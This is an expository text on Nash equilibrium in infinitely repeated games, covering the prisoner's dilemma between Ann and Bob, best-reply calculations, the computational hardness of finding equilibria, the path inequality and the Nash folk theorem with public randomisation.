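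The condition also does not explain how the players come to expect one another's strategies. Giocoli's (2004) history of the concept, *Nash Equilibrium*, contrasts it with John von Neumann's earlier theory of two-person zero-sum games. In von Neumann's theory, a player chooses a strategy that limits the damage her opponent can do, so she does not need to foresee his choice, whereas Nash equilibrium requires every player to anticipate the others correctly.

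This is a demanding requirement in a repeated game. Ann can guarantee herself 1 by always defecting, but grim trigger gives her 3 only if Bob cooperates. If he always defects and δ = 0.9, it gives her 0.8. She must also predict how he would respond if she defected, which never happens in equilibrium.

Nash's doctoral thesis has a section on this problem that the 1951 article omits. One of its two interpretations of equilibrium, which Nash called "mass action", assumes a population of people for each position in the game. Players from these populations are matched at random in each round. They don't need full knowledge of the game or special reasoning ability, because they learn from experience which strategies do well.

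This answer fits a one-period game better than a repeated one. A single play of the repeated game is the whole sequence of periods, so people would have to start over many times with new opponents. Even then, they would learn little about responses that nobody provokes. If everyone cooperates in every period, players can't tell an opponent who would punish a defection forever from one who would ignore it.

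The condition also does not determine which equilibrium occurs when there are several. Nash gives a one-period example in which the players receive 1 and 2 in one equilibrium and 2 and 1 in another. If each player plays the strategy from a different equilibrium, both get negative payoffs. He called a game solvable only if players can combine their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium.

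By that standard, the repeated prisoner's dilemma is not solvable when δ ≥ 1/3. Grim trigger for both players is an equilibrium, and so is always defect for both. But if Ann follows grim trigger and Bob always defects, they are not in equilibrium, because Ann would gain by defecting from the start. The number of equilibria also grows with patience. According to *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990), players with δ close enough to 1 can obtain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs in some Nash equilibrium.

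### From Nash to Friedman

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point as a strategy profile that "counters" itself. One profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. In the one-period prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection counters all four combinations of actions, including itself, while mutual cooperation counters none. Nash's 1951 article replaced this wording with the direct comparison of payoffs that theorists use today.

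Neither article discusses repeated games, but Nash was already applying the idea to them. His January 1950 remark about naive grim trigger concerned an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they had two colleagues play a game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs a hundred times to see whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the game easier to understand.

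Economists were slow to take up the concept. Giocoli reports a count of only 63 citations of Nash's 1950 paper between 1966 and 1983. He argues that economists of the 1950s mainly wanted to know how an economy reaches equilibrium. But Nash's definition only describes a state in which nobody wants to change plans, not how people revise their plans before they get there.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) extended the condition to discounted repeated games. Friedman used "supergame" to mean an infinite sequence of ordinary games, and his main application was to a few firms that compete in the same market period after period. In the introduction, he says his solution satisfies Nash's definition and shares some features of Nash's separate theory of bargaining. He also argues that the usual notions of a threat make no sense in such games, and proposes analysing a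 player's "temptation" instead.

Most work on infinitely repeated games at that time did not use discounting. Fudenberg and Maskin describe Friedman as an early exception and credit him with showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a stage-game equilibrium does. Mutual cooperation between Ann and Bob is such an outcome because it gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

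Repeating a stage-game equilibrium already gives an equilibrium of the repeated game. Friedman wanted to prove further that his particular solution exists, but part of the argument needed repair. In a one-page correction, *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1973) wrote that he saw no way to prove the article's third proposition from its original assumptions, and discussed how to strengthen them so that a fixed-point theorem would apply.

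## Finding a player's best deviation

A player in an infinitely repeated game has too many alternative strategies to check the Nash condition by comparing them one at a time. Grim trigger was easy to check because Bob responds to every first defection in the same way. For other strategies, theorists hold the other players' strategies fixed and calculate the highest payoff the remaining player could get. If her own strategy already gives her that payoff, she has no profitable deviation.

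### A decision problem for one player

While Bob's strategy stays fixed, Ann faces a one-person decision problem. *Should I remember more than you?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, 2011) models it as a Markov decision process, in which one person chooses an action in every period, and the action and the current state determine the payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Here the states are those of Bob's machine. Each state specifies Bob's action, or his lottery over actions, so Ann can calculate her expected payoff from anything she might do.

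If Bob plays tit-for-tat, there are two states. In state c he is about to cooperate, and in state d he is about to defect. The next state is c if Ann cooperates now and d if she defects. Let V(c) and V(d) be the highest discounted average payoffs that Ann can get from each state onward. They satisfy the Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(c) = max{ 3(1−δ) + δV(c), 4(1−δ) + δV(d) }

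V(d) = max{ −(1−δ) + δV(c), (1−δ) + δV(d) }

In each pair of braces, the first expression is Ann's payoff from cooperating now and the second is her payoff from defecting now. In both cases, she plays optimally afterwards.

With two actions in each of two states, Ann has four rules that depend only on the state.

| Ann's rule | Payoff starting from c | Payoff starting from d |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 4δ − 1 |
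| Cooperate in c, defect in d | 3 | 1 |
| Defect in c, cooperate in d | (4−δ)/(1+δ) | (4δ−1)/(1+δ) |
| Always defect | 4 − 3δ | 1 |

Always defecting is best when δ is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, Ann should cooperate in c and defect in d. Above 1/2, she should cooperate in both states, because restoring cooperation is worth accepting −1 once. The remaining rule, under which the players take turns exploiting each other, is never best.

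With δ = 0.4, for example, the solution to both equations is V(c) = 3 and V(d) = 1. In state c, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. In state d, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives −0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6.

Ann cannot do better by using a strategy that depends on the whole history. Suppose she does whatever she likes for T periods and then receives V(c) or V(d), depending on the state she has reached. By the Bellman equations, no action in the last of these periods gives her more than the value of the state she is in. The same is then true one period earlier, and so on back to the start. By continuity at infinity, replacing that final value with her actual later payoffs barely changes her total payoff when T is large.

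The game starts in state c, where Ann gets 3 by following tit-for-tat. That payoff equals V(c) exactly when δ ≥ 1/3, and the same holds for Bob. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

### Why one-shot deviations are not enough

In a one-shot deviation, a player changes one action and then returns to her strategy. Checking these deviations after every history is enough to establish subgame-perfect equilibrium, but checking them only on the path is not enough to establish Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium has no profitable one-shot deviation on the path, since that would be a profitable deviation, but a strategy profile can meet this condition without being a Nash equilibrium. Ali states as a conjecture that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, and asks students to try it on tit-for-tat.

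Suppose Ann defects in period 0 and otherwise follows tit-for-tat. Each player then copies the other's last action, so they take turns defecting, and Ann gets (4−δ)/(1+δ). This is no better than 3 when δ ≥ 1/4. Bob is in state c after every history on the path, so the comparison is the same no matter which period she first deviates in.

If Ann defects forever instead, she gets 4 − 3δ, which is more than the 3 she gets from cooperating when δ < 1/3. With δ = 0.3, defecting forever gives her 3.1, while defecting once gives about 2.85. The profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though no one-shot deviation on the path is profitable.

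The two deviations first differ in period 1, when Bob is about to punish Ann. If she follows tit-for-tat, she cooperates and her continuation payoff is only 0.15, when she could get 1 by defecting. The shortcut counts this mistake against deviating, although a player who planned her deviation would avoid it. Ann only has to plan one period ahead. If she defects in periods 0 and 1 and then returns to tit-for-tat, both players copy each other's defections forever and she gets 3.1.

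This profitable deviation changes Ann's action after only two histories, the empty one and DC. The change after DC is itself a profitable one-shot deviation, but the shortcut doesn't check it because DC is off the path. Ali's proof of the one-shot test for subgame perfection starts from a profitable deviation with finitely many changes and works backward from the last, discarding unprofitable changes until it reaches a profitable one. Here it stops at DC, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will stop on the path.

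The shortcut can also give different answers for behaviourally equivalent strategies. Mutual grim trigger and mutual naive grim trigger are both Nash equilibria exactly when δ ≥ 1/3. Under grim trigger, Ann defects after DC, which is her best reply to Bob's punishment, so the shortcut gives the correct threshold. Under naive grim trigger, she cooperates once more after DC and gets −1 before both defect forever. Her one-shot deviation is therefore worth 4 − 5δ + 2δ², and the shortcut wrongly classifies the profile as an equilibrium when δ is between about 0.22 and 1/3. The Bellman equations avoid this error because they combine each current action with the best continuation, whatever Ann's own strategy prescribes.

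Whether the shortcut fails for tit-for-tat depends on the payoffs. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, and S the payoff from cooperating against a defector. Defecting once and returning to tit-for-tat is unprofitable when δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S). Defecting forever is unprofitable when δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), the same threshold as for grim trigger. Mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium when both conditions hold. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the two thresholds are equal.

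| Game | T, R, P, S | Defecting once is unprofitable from | Defecting forever is unprofitable from | Nash equilibrium from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 4, 3, 1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Burkov and Chaib-draa | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Another prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

In the last game, a player's payoff from being exploited is only slightly lower than from mutual defection, so taking turns is the more profitable deviation. The shortcut gives the right answer in that game and in Burkov and Chaib-draa's game, but only because of the payoffs in those games.

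### How much a player needs to remember

Levínský and colleagues study how much memory a player needs for a best reply. If Bob's strategy is a machine with k states, Ann has a best reply that uses no more than k states and no randomisation. If Bob remembers only the last k periods, Ann also needs to remember only those periods. The result extends to several opponents, whom Ann can treat as one player. The state of the combined machine lists the state of each opponent's machine, so three opponents with two states each form a machine with at most eight.

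The method also works if Bob randomises. Suppose he plays a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, in which he cooperates after a defection with probability q. After Ann has defected, she expects 1 + 3q from defecting again. Defecting forever is therefore worth 4(1−δ) + δ(1+3q) to her, so it is unprofitable when δ ≥ 1/(3(1−q)). Alternating between defecting and cooperating is unprofitable when δ ≥ 1/(4(1−q)), which is a lower threshold. If both players use this strategy and δ = 0.9, they are in equilibrium as long as q is at most about 0.63.

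The result on memory requires that Bob can work out his next state from his current state and the latest actions. Levínský and colleagues give an example without this property. One player rewards the other for choosing action 1 in the first period and action 2 in the third, but puts the histories before those two periods in the same category. If the other player distinguishes only these categories, she has to use the same action or lottery in both periods, so she cannot be sure of both rewards.

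All this assumes that Ann knows Bob's machine. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* shows that the problem can be much harder if she doesn't. In their example, Bob defects until Ann has played a secret sequence of n − 1 actions. He then cooperates for as long as she defects, and starts over if she cooperates. His machine has n states, and Ann's best reply is to play the sequence and then defect forever. But however she searches for the sequence, there is one she won't play in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ periods. With 21 states, that is more than a million periods.

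### When a best reply exists

With discounting and finitely many actions, every strategy has a best reply, even a strategy that no finite machine can carry out. Ann can treat each history as a separate state, because the theorem on decision processes that Levínský and colleagues use allows a countably infinite number of states.

A best reply may not exist if players can choose from a continuum of actions. Levínský and colleagues describe a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and the second player's payoff is the sum of the two numbers. The first player starts with 0. In later periods, she chooses 1 if the second player's last number was below 1, and 0 otherwise. The second player would like to choose the largest number below 1, but there isn't one. If he chooses 1 − ε every period, he gets 1 + δ − ε, so he can always do slightly better by making ε smaller.

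Without discounting, a player may also have no best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, construct a strategy that rewards waiting. In Ann and Bob's game, with periods numbered from 1, Bob follows it by defecting until Ann first defects. If she first defects in period n, he then defects in every later period whose number is a multiple of n + 1 and cooperates in all others. If Ann keeps defecting, her long-run average payoff is (4n+1)/(n+1). This is 2.5 if she starts at once, 3.7 if she waits until period 9, and 3.97 if she waits until period 99. Waiting longer always raises her average, but if she never defects she gets −1. With discounting, the low payoffs she gets while waiting also count. For δ = 0.9, her best reply is to defect from period 2 onward, which is worth about 2.33.

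### Best replies that no program can compute

A player may have a best reply that no program can carry out. A strategy is computable if some Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can work out its action after every history. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) prove that in many discounted games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

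The proof uses a problem that no program can solve. Suppose all programs are numbered and each runs with its own number as input. Let A be the programs that stop and output 0, and B the programs that stop and output something else. The rest never stop. No program can always stop and output 1 for every program in A and 0 for every program in B. If such a program output 0 when run on its own number, it would belong to A and should have output 1. If it output 1, it would belong to B and should have output 0.

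Dargaj and Simonsen build this problem into a repeated game without discounting. Suppose Ann and Bob normally cooperate, but Bob uses periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In the nth test, Ann has to cooperate if program n is in A and defect if it is in B. Bob cannot tell at once whether she was right, so he runs the programs for longer as the game goes on. If he discovers a wrong answer, he defects forever. The tests are too rare to affect long-run averages, so Ann's best reply is to pass them all. A strategy that does this exists, but any program that carried it out could also sort the programs into A and B.

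For two-player games with payoffs evaluated by the limit of averages, Dargaj and Simonsen show that Bob has a computable strategy with a best reply but no computable best reply if and only if some outcome of the stage game gives Ann more than her minmax payoff. If his strategy must also be part of a Nash equilibrium, the condition becomes that Ann has at least two actions and some equilibrium gives her more than her minmax payoff. Requiring subgame perfection does not change this condition. Their results cover only pure strategies, and they leave open a full characterisation for discounted games.

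For a fixed discount factor, Ann can at least compute a nearly optimal reply. With δ = 0.9, play after the first 59 periods can change her payoff by less than 0.01. If Bob's strategy is pure and computable, a program could try every sequence of actions for those periods and choose the best. Without discounting, even this may be impossible. Fortnow and Whang construct a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma that is quick to compute and has a best reply, but every computable reply falls short of it by at least 1. The result also holds with discounting if a single reply must stay nearly optimal as δ approaches 1.

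There are about 6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of 59 actions, so a reply can be computable in principle but impractical to compute. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* similarly objects to modeling players as unrestricted Turing machines, because these can use any amount of time and storage.

### Finding an equilibrium

Calculating best replies can test a given profile but not find one. For two players, *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) credits Littman and Stone with a fast algorithm for finding one. It finds payoffs above both players' minmax payoffs and supports them with strategies that include a threat to hold any deviator to the minmax payoff.

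With three players, even calculating the punishment is hard. Borgs and colleagues show this with a game based on a network of n points. Two players each choose a point and one of three colours, and the third tries to guess a point that one of them chose. The third player wins if the guess is right, if the others gave the same point different colours, or if they gave linked points the same colour. The others can hold the third player's chance of winning down to 1/n if, and only if, the whole network can be coloured so that linked points always have different colours. A precise method for calculating minmax payoffs would therefore also determine whether such a colouring exists. That problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

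Players don't need to know their minmax payoffs if they simply repeat a stage-game equilibrium. But finding a stage-game equilibrium is also hard, even for two players. It is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem. The folk theorem suggested that some other equilibrium of the repeated game might be easier to find. Borgs and colleagues prove that, in general, this is not true for three or more players.

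They add a player called the kibitzer, a word for a spectator who offers unwanted advice. In each period, the kibitzer names another player and an action that player could have taken instead. If the switch would have gained the named player something, that player pays the kibitzer the gain. If it would have lost the player something, the kibitzer pays the player the loss. These transfers are the only payoffs. Suppose Carol is the kibitzer for Ann and Bob's prisoner's dilemma. If Ann and Bob both cooperate and Carol names Ann and the action "defect", Ann pays Carol 1. If both defect, the most Carol can get is 0.

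All payments go from one player to another, and each player can guarantee at least 0, so everyone gets exactly 0 in equilibrium. If Ann and Bob departed from a stage-game equilibrium on the equilibrium path, Carol could collect a positive payment and secure 0 afterwards. They must therefore play a stage-game equilibrium in every period, however patient they are. The same holds for any game to which the kibitzer is added, so an algorithm that found equilibria of three-player repeated games would also find equilibria of two-player one-period games. The hardness result also covers approximate equilibria, provided the permitted error and the gap between δ and 1 don't shrink too fast as the game gets larger.

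In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), Halpern, Pass and Seeman accept the proof but dispute its significance. They argue that if computing time matters because players have limited resources, deviations should be subject to the same limits. They also let players remember earlier calculations. With these changes, they find approximate equilibria in polynomial time.

In this equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of actions. If someone deviates, the others use their next moves as a code, with some actions standing for 0 and others for 1. They exchange encryption keys this way and then send each other a secret random number. This lets them coordinate their later punishments, although the deviator sees every move. A coordinated punishment is at least as harsh as one in which the punishers randomise independently, and its probabilities are easy to calculate.

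| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | Any strategy | Only strategies computable in polynomial time |
| Memory of earlier calculations | None | A limited amount |
| Unproved assumption | PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| Approximate equilibrium for three or more players | Hard to find | Found in polynomial time |

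The result depends on the restriction on deviations, because a deviator with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and predict the punishers' moves. Halpern and colleagues also point out that memory would make no real difference to such a player, who could redo the earlier calculations. Their profile is therefore an equilibrium only under a weaker condition than the usual Nash one. The weaker condition better describes players who have to calculate their strategies, but it does not make ordinary Nash equilibria easier to find.

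These hardness results concern the worst case, so an algorithm can still work well on many games. Burkov and Chaib-draa approximate the subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs of discounted games, all of which are also Nash equilibrium payoffs. Their algorithm starts with a box large enough to contain all of these payoffs, divides it into smaller boxes, and discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium payoff. It also produces strategies as finite machines, so that artificial agents with limited memory can use them. Using finite machines loses little precision, because Kalai and Stanford proved that for every subgame-perfect equilibrium, there is a finite machine that gives nearly the same payoffs and from which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating after any history.

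## Which paths of play a Nash equilibrium can sustain

Theorists can work out which paths of play a Nash equilibrium could produce, instead of testing strategy profiles one at a time. If the path involves no randomisation, the test is one inequality for each player and period. The player must get at least as much by staying on the path as by leaving it and facing the harshest possible punishment.

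### The minmax bound

Every player's discounted average payoff in a Nash equilibrium is at least her minmax payoff. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* proves this by considering a player who, in every period, plays a best response to what the others are about to do. Ann can do this because she knows Bob's strategy and has seen the history, so she knows his next action or the lottery from which he will draw it. Her expected payoff in each period is then at least 1, the lowest payoff to which Bob can hold her, and so is her discounted average. A profile that gave her less could not be an equilibrium, because she would gain by switching to this strategy.

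The argument also works from any later history on the path, so continuation payoffs on the path cannot fall below the minmax payoff either. The payoff in a single period can fall below it if later payoffs make up the difference, so Ann may accept −1 today.

When all players use pure strategies, the lower bound on each player's equilibrium payoff is the minmax payoff against pure punishments, as Ali asks students to prove. In matching pennies this bound is 1 for each player, because a player who foresees the opponent's choice can always win. But the two payoffs add up to 0 in every period, so the players cannot both get 1, and the repeated game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium for any δ.

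Fudenberg and Maskin point out that, with three or more players, the punishers can sometimes hold a player below her usual minmax payoff by coordinating on a random signal that she cannot see. Their article, like most work on repeated games, rules out such signals. Halpern and colleagues use encrypted punishments to create one.

### The path inequality

For a given path, let Vᵢ(t) be player i's continuation payoff from period t onward. Let dᵢ(t) be the highest payoff she could get in period t while the others take their actions on the path, and let mᵢ be her minmax payoff. Some Nash equilibrium produces the path if and only if, for every player i and every period t,

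Vᵢ(t) ≥ (1−δ) · dᵢ(t) + δ · mᵢ.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for Ann in some period t. She can follow the path until then, take the action that pays her d(t), and play a best response in every later period. Bob cannot hold her payoff below m in any of those later periods, so from period t onward this plan is worth at least (1−δ)d(t) + δm. This is more than V(t), so she gains by deviating from any strategy that produces the path.

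To see that the inequality is sufficient, suppose it always holds and the players use the following strategies. Everyone follows the path until a single player deviates from it. From then on, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff in every period, whatever that player does. If several players deviate in the same period, everyone ignores the deviations and continues along the path. Now suppose Ann first deviates in period t. Her payoffs before t do not change. She gets at most d(t) in period t and at most m in every later period, which by the inequality is worth no more than V(t). She therefore cannot gain by deviating, and the same argument applies to every other player.

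By the minmax bound, no threat is harsher than holding a deviator to their minmax payoff forever, so if this threat cannot sustain a path, no threat can. Nash equilibrium, unlike subgame-perfect equilibrium, does not require that the punishers would want to carry out the threat.

Subtracting the payoff on the path in period t, uᵢ(t), gives an equivalent form:

(1−δ) · (dᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t)) ≤ δ · (Vᵢ(t+1) − mᵢ).

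The left side is the gain from deviating now, and the right side is the loss from punishment later.

The threat of minmax can sustain paths that the threat of a stage-game equilibrium cannot. Ali gives an example called "Destroy the World":

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Ann plays D | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

In the only stage-game equilibrium, Ann plays D and Bob plays L. Ann gets 6 there, so the threat of returning to it would not deter her from leaving a path that gives her 5. But Bob can hold her to 0 by playing R. With this threat, a Nash equilibrium can sustain the path on which they always play U and L if 5 ≥ 6(1−δ), which means δ ≥ 1/6. Bob would lose 10 in every period if he carried out the threat, but he never has to do so on the path.

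### Cooperation and alternation

If Ann and Bob cooperate in every period, the inequality is 3 ≥ 4(1−δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Grim trigger already uses the harshest threat, so no strategies can sustain permanent cooperation when δ is below 1/3.

Suppose the players take turns defecting alone, so that Ann gets 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on. When she is due to cooperate, her continuation payoff is (4δ−1)/(1+δ). Defecting would give her 1 now and in every later period, so she stays on the path only if (4δ−1)/(1+δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 2/3. When she is due to defect, she is already playing her best response, so the test requires only that her continuation payoff in the next period be at least 1, which gives the same threshold. Bob faces the same conditions one period later, so an equilibrium can produce this path exactly when δ ≥ 2/3.

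Let T be the payoff for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. The threshold discount factor is (T−R)/(T−P) for constant cooperation and (P−S)/(T−P) for alternation.

| T, R, P, S | Constant cooperation from | Alternating lone defections from |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, −1 (Ann and Bob) | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
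| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Constant cooperation is hard to sustain when a player gains a lot by exploiting a cooperator, and alternation is hard to sustain when a player loses a lot by being exploited. In the last game, a player gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator but loses only 1 by cooperating against a defector. Players with δ = 0.3 can alternate in that game but cannot always cooperate.

### The Nash folk theorem

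The path inequality applies to one path at a time, whereas the Nash folk theorem describes all the payoffs that sufficiently patient players can reach. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the theorem covers every list of payoffs in the stage game's feasible set that gives each player strictly more than their own minmax payoff. For any such list, if the players discount the future little enough, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs.

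For the proof, suppose first that a single combination of actions gives the players the target payoffs v₁, …, vₙ. They play this combination in every period. If player i deviates alone, the others hold her to her minmax payoff forever, and everyone ignores simultaneous deviations. Her continuation payoff on the path is always vᵢ, and her best deviation payoff is always the same number dᵢ. The path inequality therefore reduces to the threshold formula for permanent punishment, with the minmax payoff as the punishment payoff:

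δ ≥ (dᵢ − vᵢ) / (dᵢ − mᵢ).

The right side is less than 1 because vᵢ is greater than mᵢ. Each player has such a threshold, and the profile is an equilibrium if δ is at least the highest of them. As Fudenberg and Maskin explain, the prospect of permanent minmax punishment outweighs any momentary gain.

The proof requires each player's target payoff vᵢ to be strictly above her minmax payoff mᵢ. If vᵢ equalled mᵢ, the punishment would not lower player i's payoff, so she would deviate whenever she could gain by it. Fudenberg and Maskin mention an example by Forges, Mertens and Neyman in which the theorem fails without this assumption.

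In Ann and Bob's game, the feasible pairs form a four-sided region with corners at (3, 3), (4, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 4). The pairs that give both players at least 1 form a smaller region with corners at (1, 1), (3.5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3.5). The theorem covers every pair in the smaller region that gives both players more than 1. One of these is 3.4 for Ann and 1.4 for Bob, but no single combination of actions gives those payoffs, so the players have to use more than one.

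### Public randomisation

Fudenberg and Maskin complete the proof by assuming that all players see a random signal, such as a coin toss, before they act in each period. Histories then include past signals as well as past actions. The signal lets the players randomise jointly over combinations of actions, which they generally cannot do by randomising separately.

Ali illustrates the difference with a former couple who both prefer one concert to another but want to avoid each other. If they go to different concerts, the one at the better concert gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they meet, both get nothing. To average 2 each, they must never meet. If they randomise independently, they always risk meeting, but they can avoid this by letting a public coin toss decide who goes to which concert. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because both outcomes are equilibria of the stage game.

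In the prisoner's dilemma, the players must also be willing to follow the signal. To get payoffs of 3.4 for Ann and 1.4 for Bob, they use it to select mutual cooperation with probability 0.6 and Ann's lone defection with probability 0.4. Bob is most tempted to deviate when the signal selects Ann's lone defection. If he also defected, he would gain 2 immediately but lose an average of 0.4 in every later period. He follows the signal if 0.4δ ≥ 2(1−δ), or δ ≥ 5/6. If the arrangement gave him only 1.1, he would follow it only from about δ = 0.95. The patience the theorem requires therefore depends on the target payoffs.

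Without a signal, players can vary their actions over time. The couple could take turns at the better concert, but whoever goes first would do slightly better, averaging about 2.05 to the other's 1.95 when δ = 0.9. Fudenberg and Maskin thought in their 1986 article that players without a signal could only approximate some payoffs, but they corrected this in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (1991), showing that sufficiently patient players can reach them exactly.

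They use an algorithm that Sorin found earlier. Each outcome has a target share of the total discounted weight, and in every period the players choose the outcome that is furthest short of its target. With m outcomes, this produces the exact payoffs if δ is above 1 − 1/m. For the couple, each of the two good outcomes has a target of one half. With δ = 0.9, if Ann goes to the better concert first, the next seven turns go to Bob, Bob, Ann, Bob, Ann, Ann and Bob. The infinite sequence gives each of them exactly 2.

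A sequence with the right average can still fail the path inequality. With δ = 0.9, Ann and Bob could average roughly 3.4 and 1.4 by cooperating for nine periods and then letting Ann exploit Bob forever. But Bob's continuation payoff would drop to −1 once the exploitation began, so he would defect. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore apply the algorithm to short cycles of outcomes, each with an average close to the target. For high enough δ, this keeps every continuation payoff as close to the target as they like.

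One suitable cycle for Ann and Bob lasts five periods. They cooperate in the first, third and fifth, and Ann defects alone in the second and fourth. If they repeat it forever with δ = 0.9, Ann averages about 3.40 and Bob about 1.41. The path passes the test when δ is at least about 0.86. This threshold is slightly above the 5/6 they need with a public signal, because Bob's continuation payoff falls and rises over the cycle.

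### How equilibrium payoffs jump

The set of equilibrium payoffs can expand abruptly as δ rises. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which both players must defect in every period of any equilibrium if δ is below 1/2. When δ reaches 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including one in which both players cooperate forever.

The game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 has this threshold. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so each act of cooperation adds 1 to their total. Sorin's proof for the game with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0 also works here and allows the players to randomise.

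Let N(t) be the expected number of players who cooperate in period t of an equilibrium. A player who is about to cooperate could instead defect from then on. She would save the cost of 1 now and still get at least 1 in every later period. In equilibrium, what she expects above 1 in later periods must be worth at least as much as this saving. Adding the conditions for both players gives

(1−δ) · N(t) ≤ δ · (discounted average of N in later periods).

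Let N* be the smallest number that N(t) never exceeds. The average on the right cannot exceed N* either, so (1−δ)N(t) ≤ δN* in every period, and therefore (1−δ)N* ≤ δN*. If anyone ever cooperates, N* is positive, so δ must be at least 1/2.

With Ann and Bob's payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up at least 1. The players' total is higher than under mutual defection by 1 if one of them cooperates and by 4 if both do, so the gain is at most 2 per cooperator. The same steps give 1−δ ≤ 2δ, so nobody cooperates in any Nash equilibrium when δ is below 1/3. Sorin's general formula for the prisoner's dilemma gives the lower of the two thresholds in each row of the table above.

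Sorin also finds the exact equilibrium payoffs at the threshold in the game with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0. When δ is below 1/4, each player gets 1. At δ = 1/4, the players can reach every pair of payoffs between 1 and 4. They do this by randomising in period 0 and then copying each other's last action, and they defect forever if anyone departs from this plan. If Bob cooperates in period 0, Ann gets 4 whether she cooperates forever or defects and starts alternating defections. If Bob defects, she gets 1 whichever action she takes in period 0. She is therefore willing to randomise, and her expected payoff depends only on Bob's probability of cooperating. For example, if both cooperate with probability ½ in period 0, each expects 2.5.

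A few more payoff pairs are possible at δ = 1/4. For example, Ann gets 4.75 and Bob gets 1 if Ann defects alone once and both then cooperate forever. This pair may not be possible if the players are slightly more patient, because it requires a weight of exactly ¾ on Ann's lone defection and ¼ on mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.3, no sequence of the two outcomes has those weights, and Ann's later payoffs cannot vary enough to make her willing to randomise between cooperating and defecting. Sorin remarks that finding the exact set for other discount factors seems quite difficult.

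If players observe public random signals, they can use the first one to choose between two equilibria, so any weighted average of two equilibrium payoff pairs is also an equilibrium payoff pair. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example in which this fails for subgame-perfect equilibrium without a signal, however high δ is. In the same example, raising δ can also remove payoffs from the set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs, which cannot happen when a signal is available.

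In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) finds a jump at some δ below 1 unsurprising because a repeated game with heavy discounting should resemble the one-period game. Some value of δ therefore has to separate heavy from light discounting.

### No particular prediction

The folk theorem shows that many outcomes are possible but gives no reason to expect one over another. With δ = 0.9, Ann and Bob have equilibria in which they always defect, always cooperate, take turns defecting or repeat the five-period cycle.

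Even a long record of play may rule out very little. Suppose Bob exploits Ann for the first ten periods and both cooperate forever after. Ann's continuation payoff at the start is 4δ¹⁰ − 1, and she stays on the path if this is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.933. An observer who saw only those ten periods might conclude that Ann was not responding to incentives, although she was following an equilibrium strategy. Rasmusen proves more generally that, under mild conditions on the game, any actions over any finite number of periods can begin a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

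Rasmusen argues that some models of repeated games therefore have no observable implications. Economists who favour one equilibrium must explain why it is more plausible than the others, not just show that it exists.

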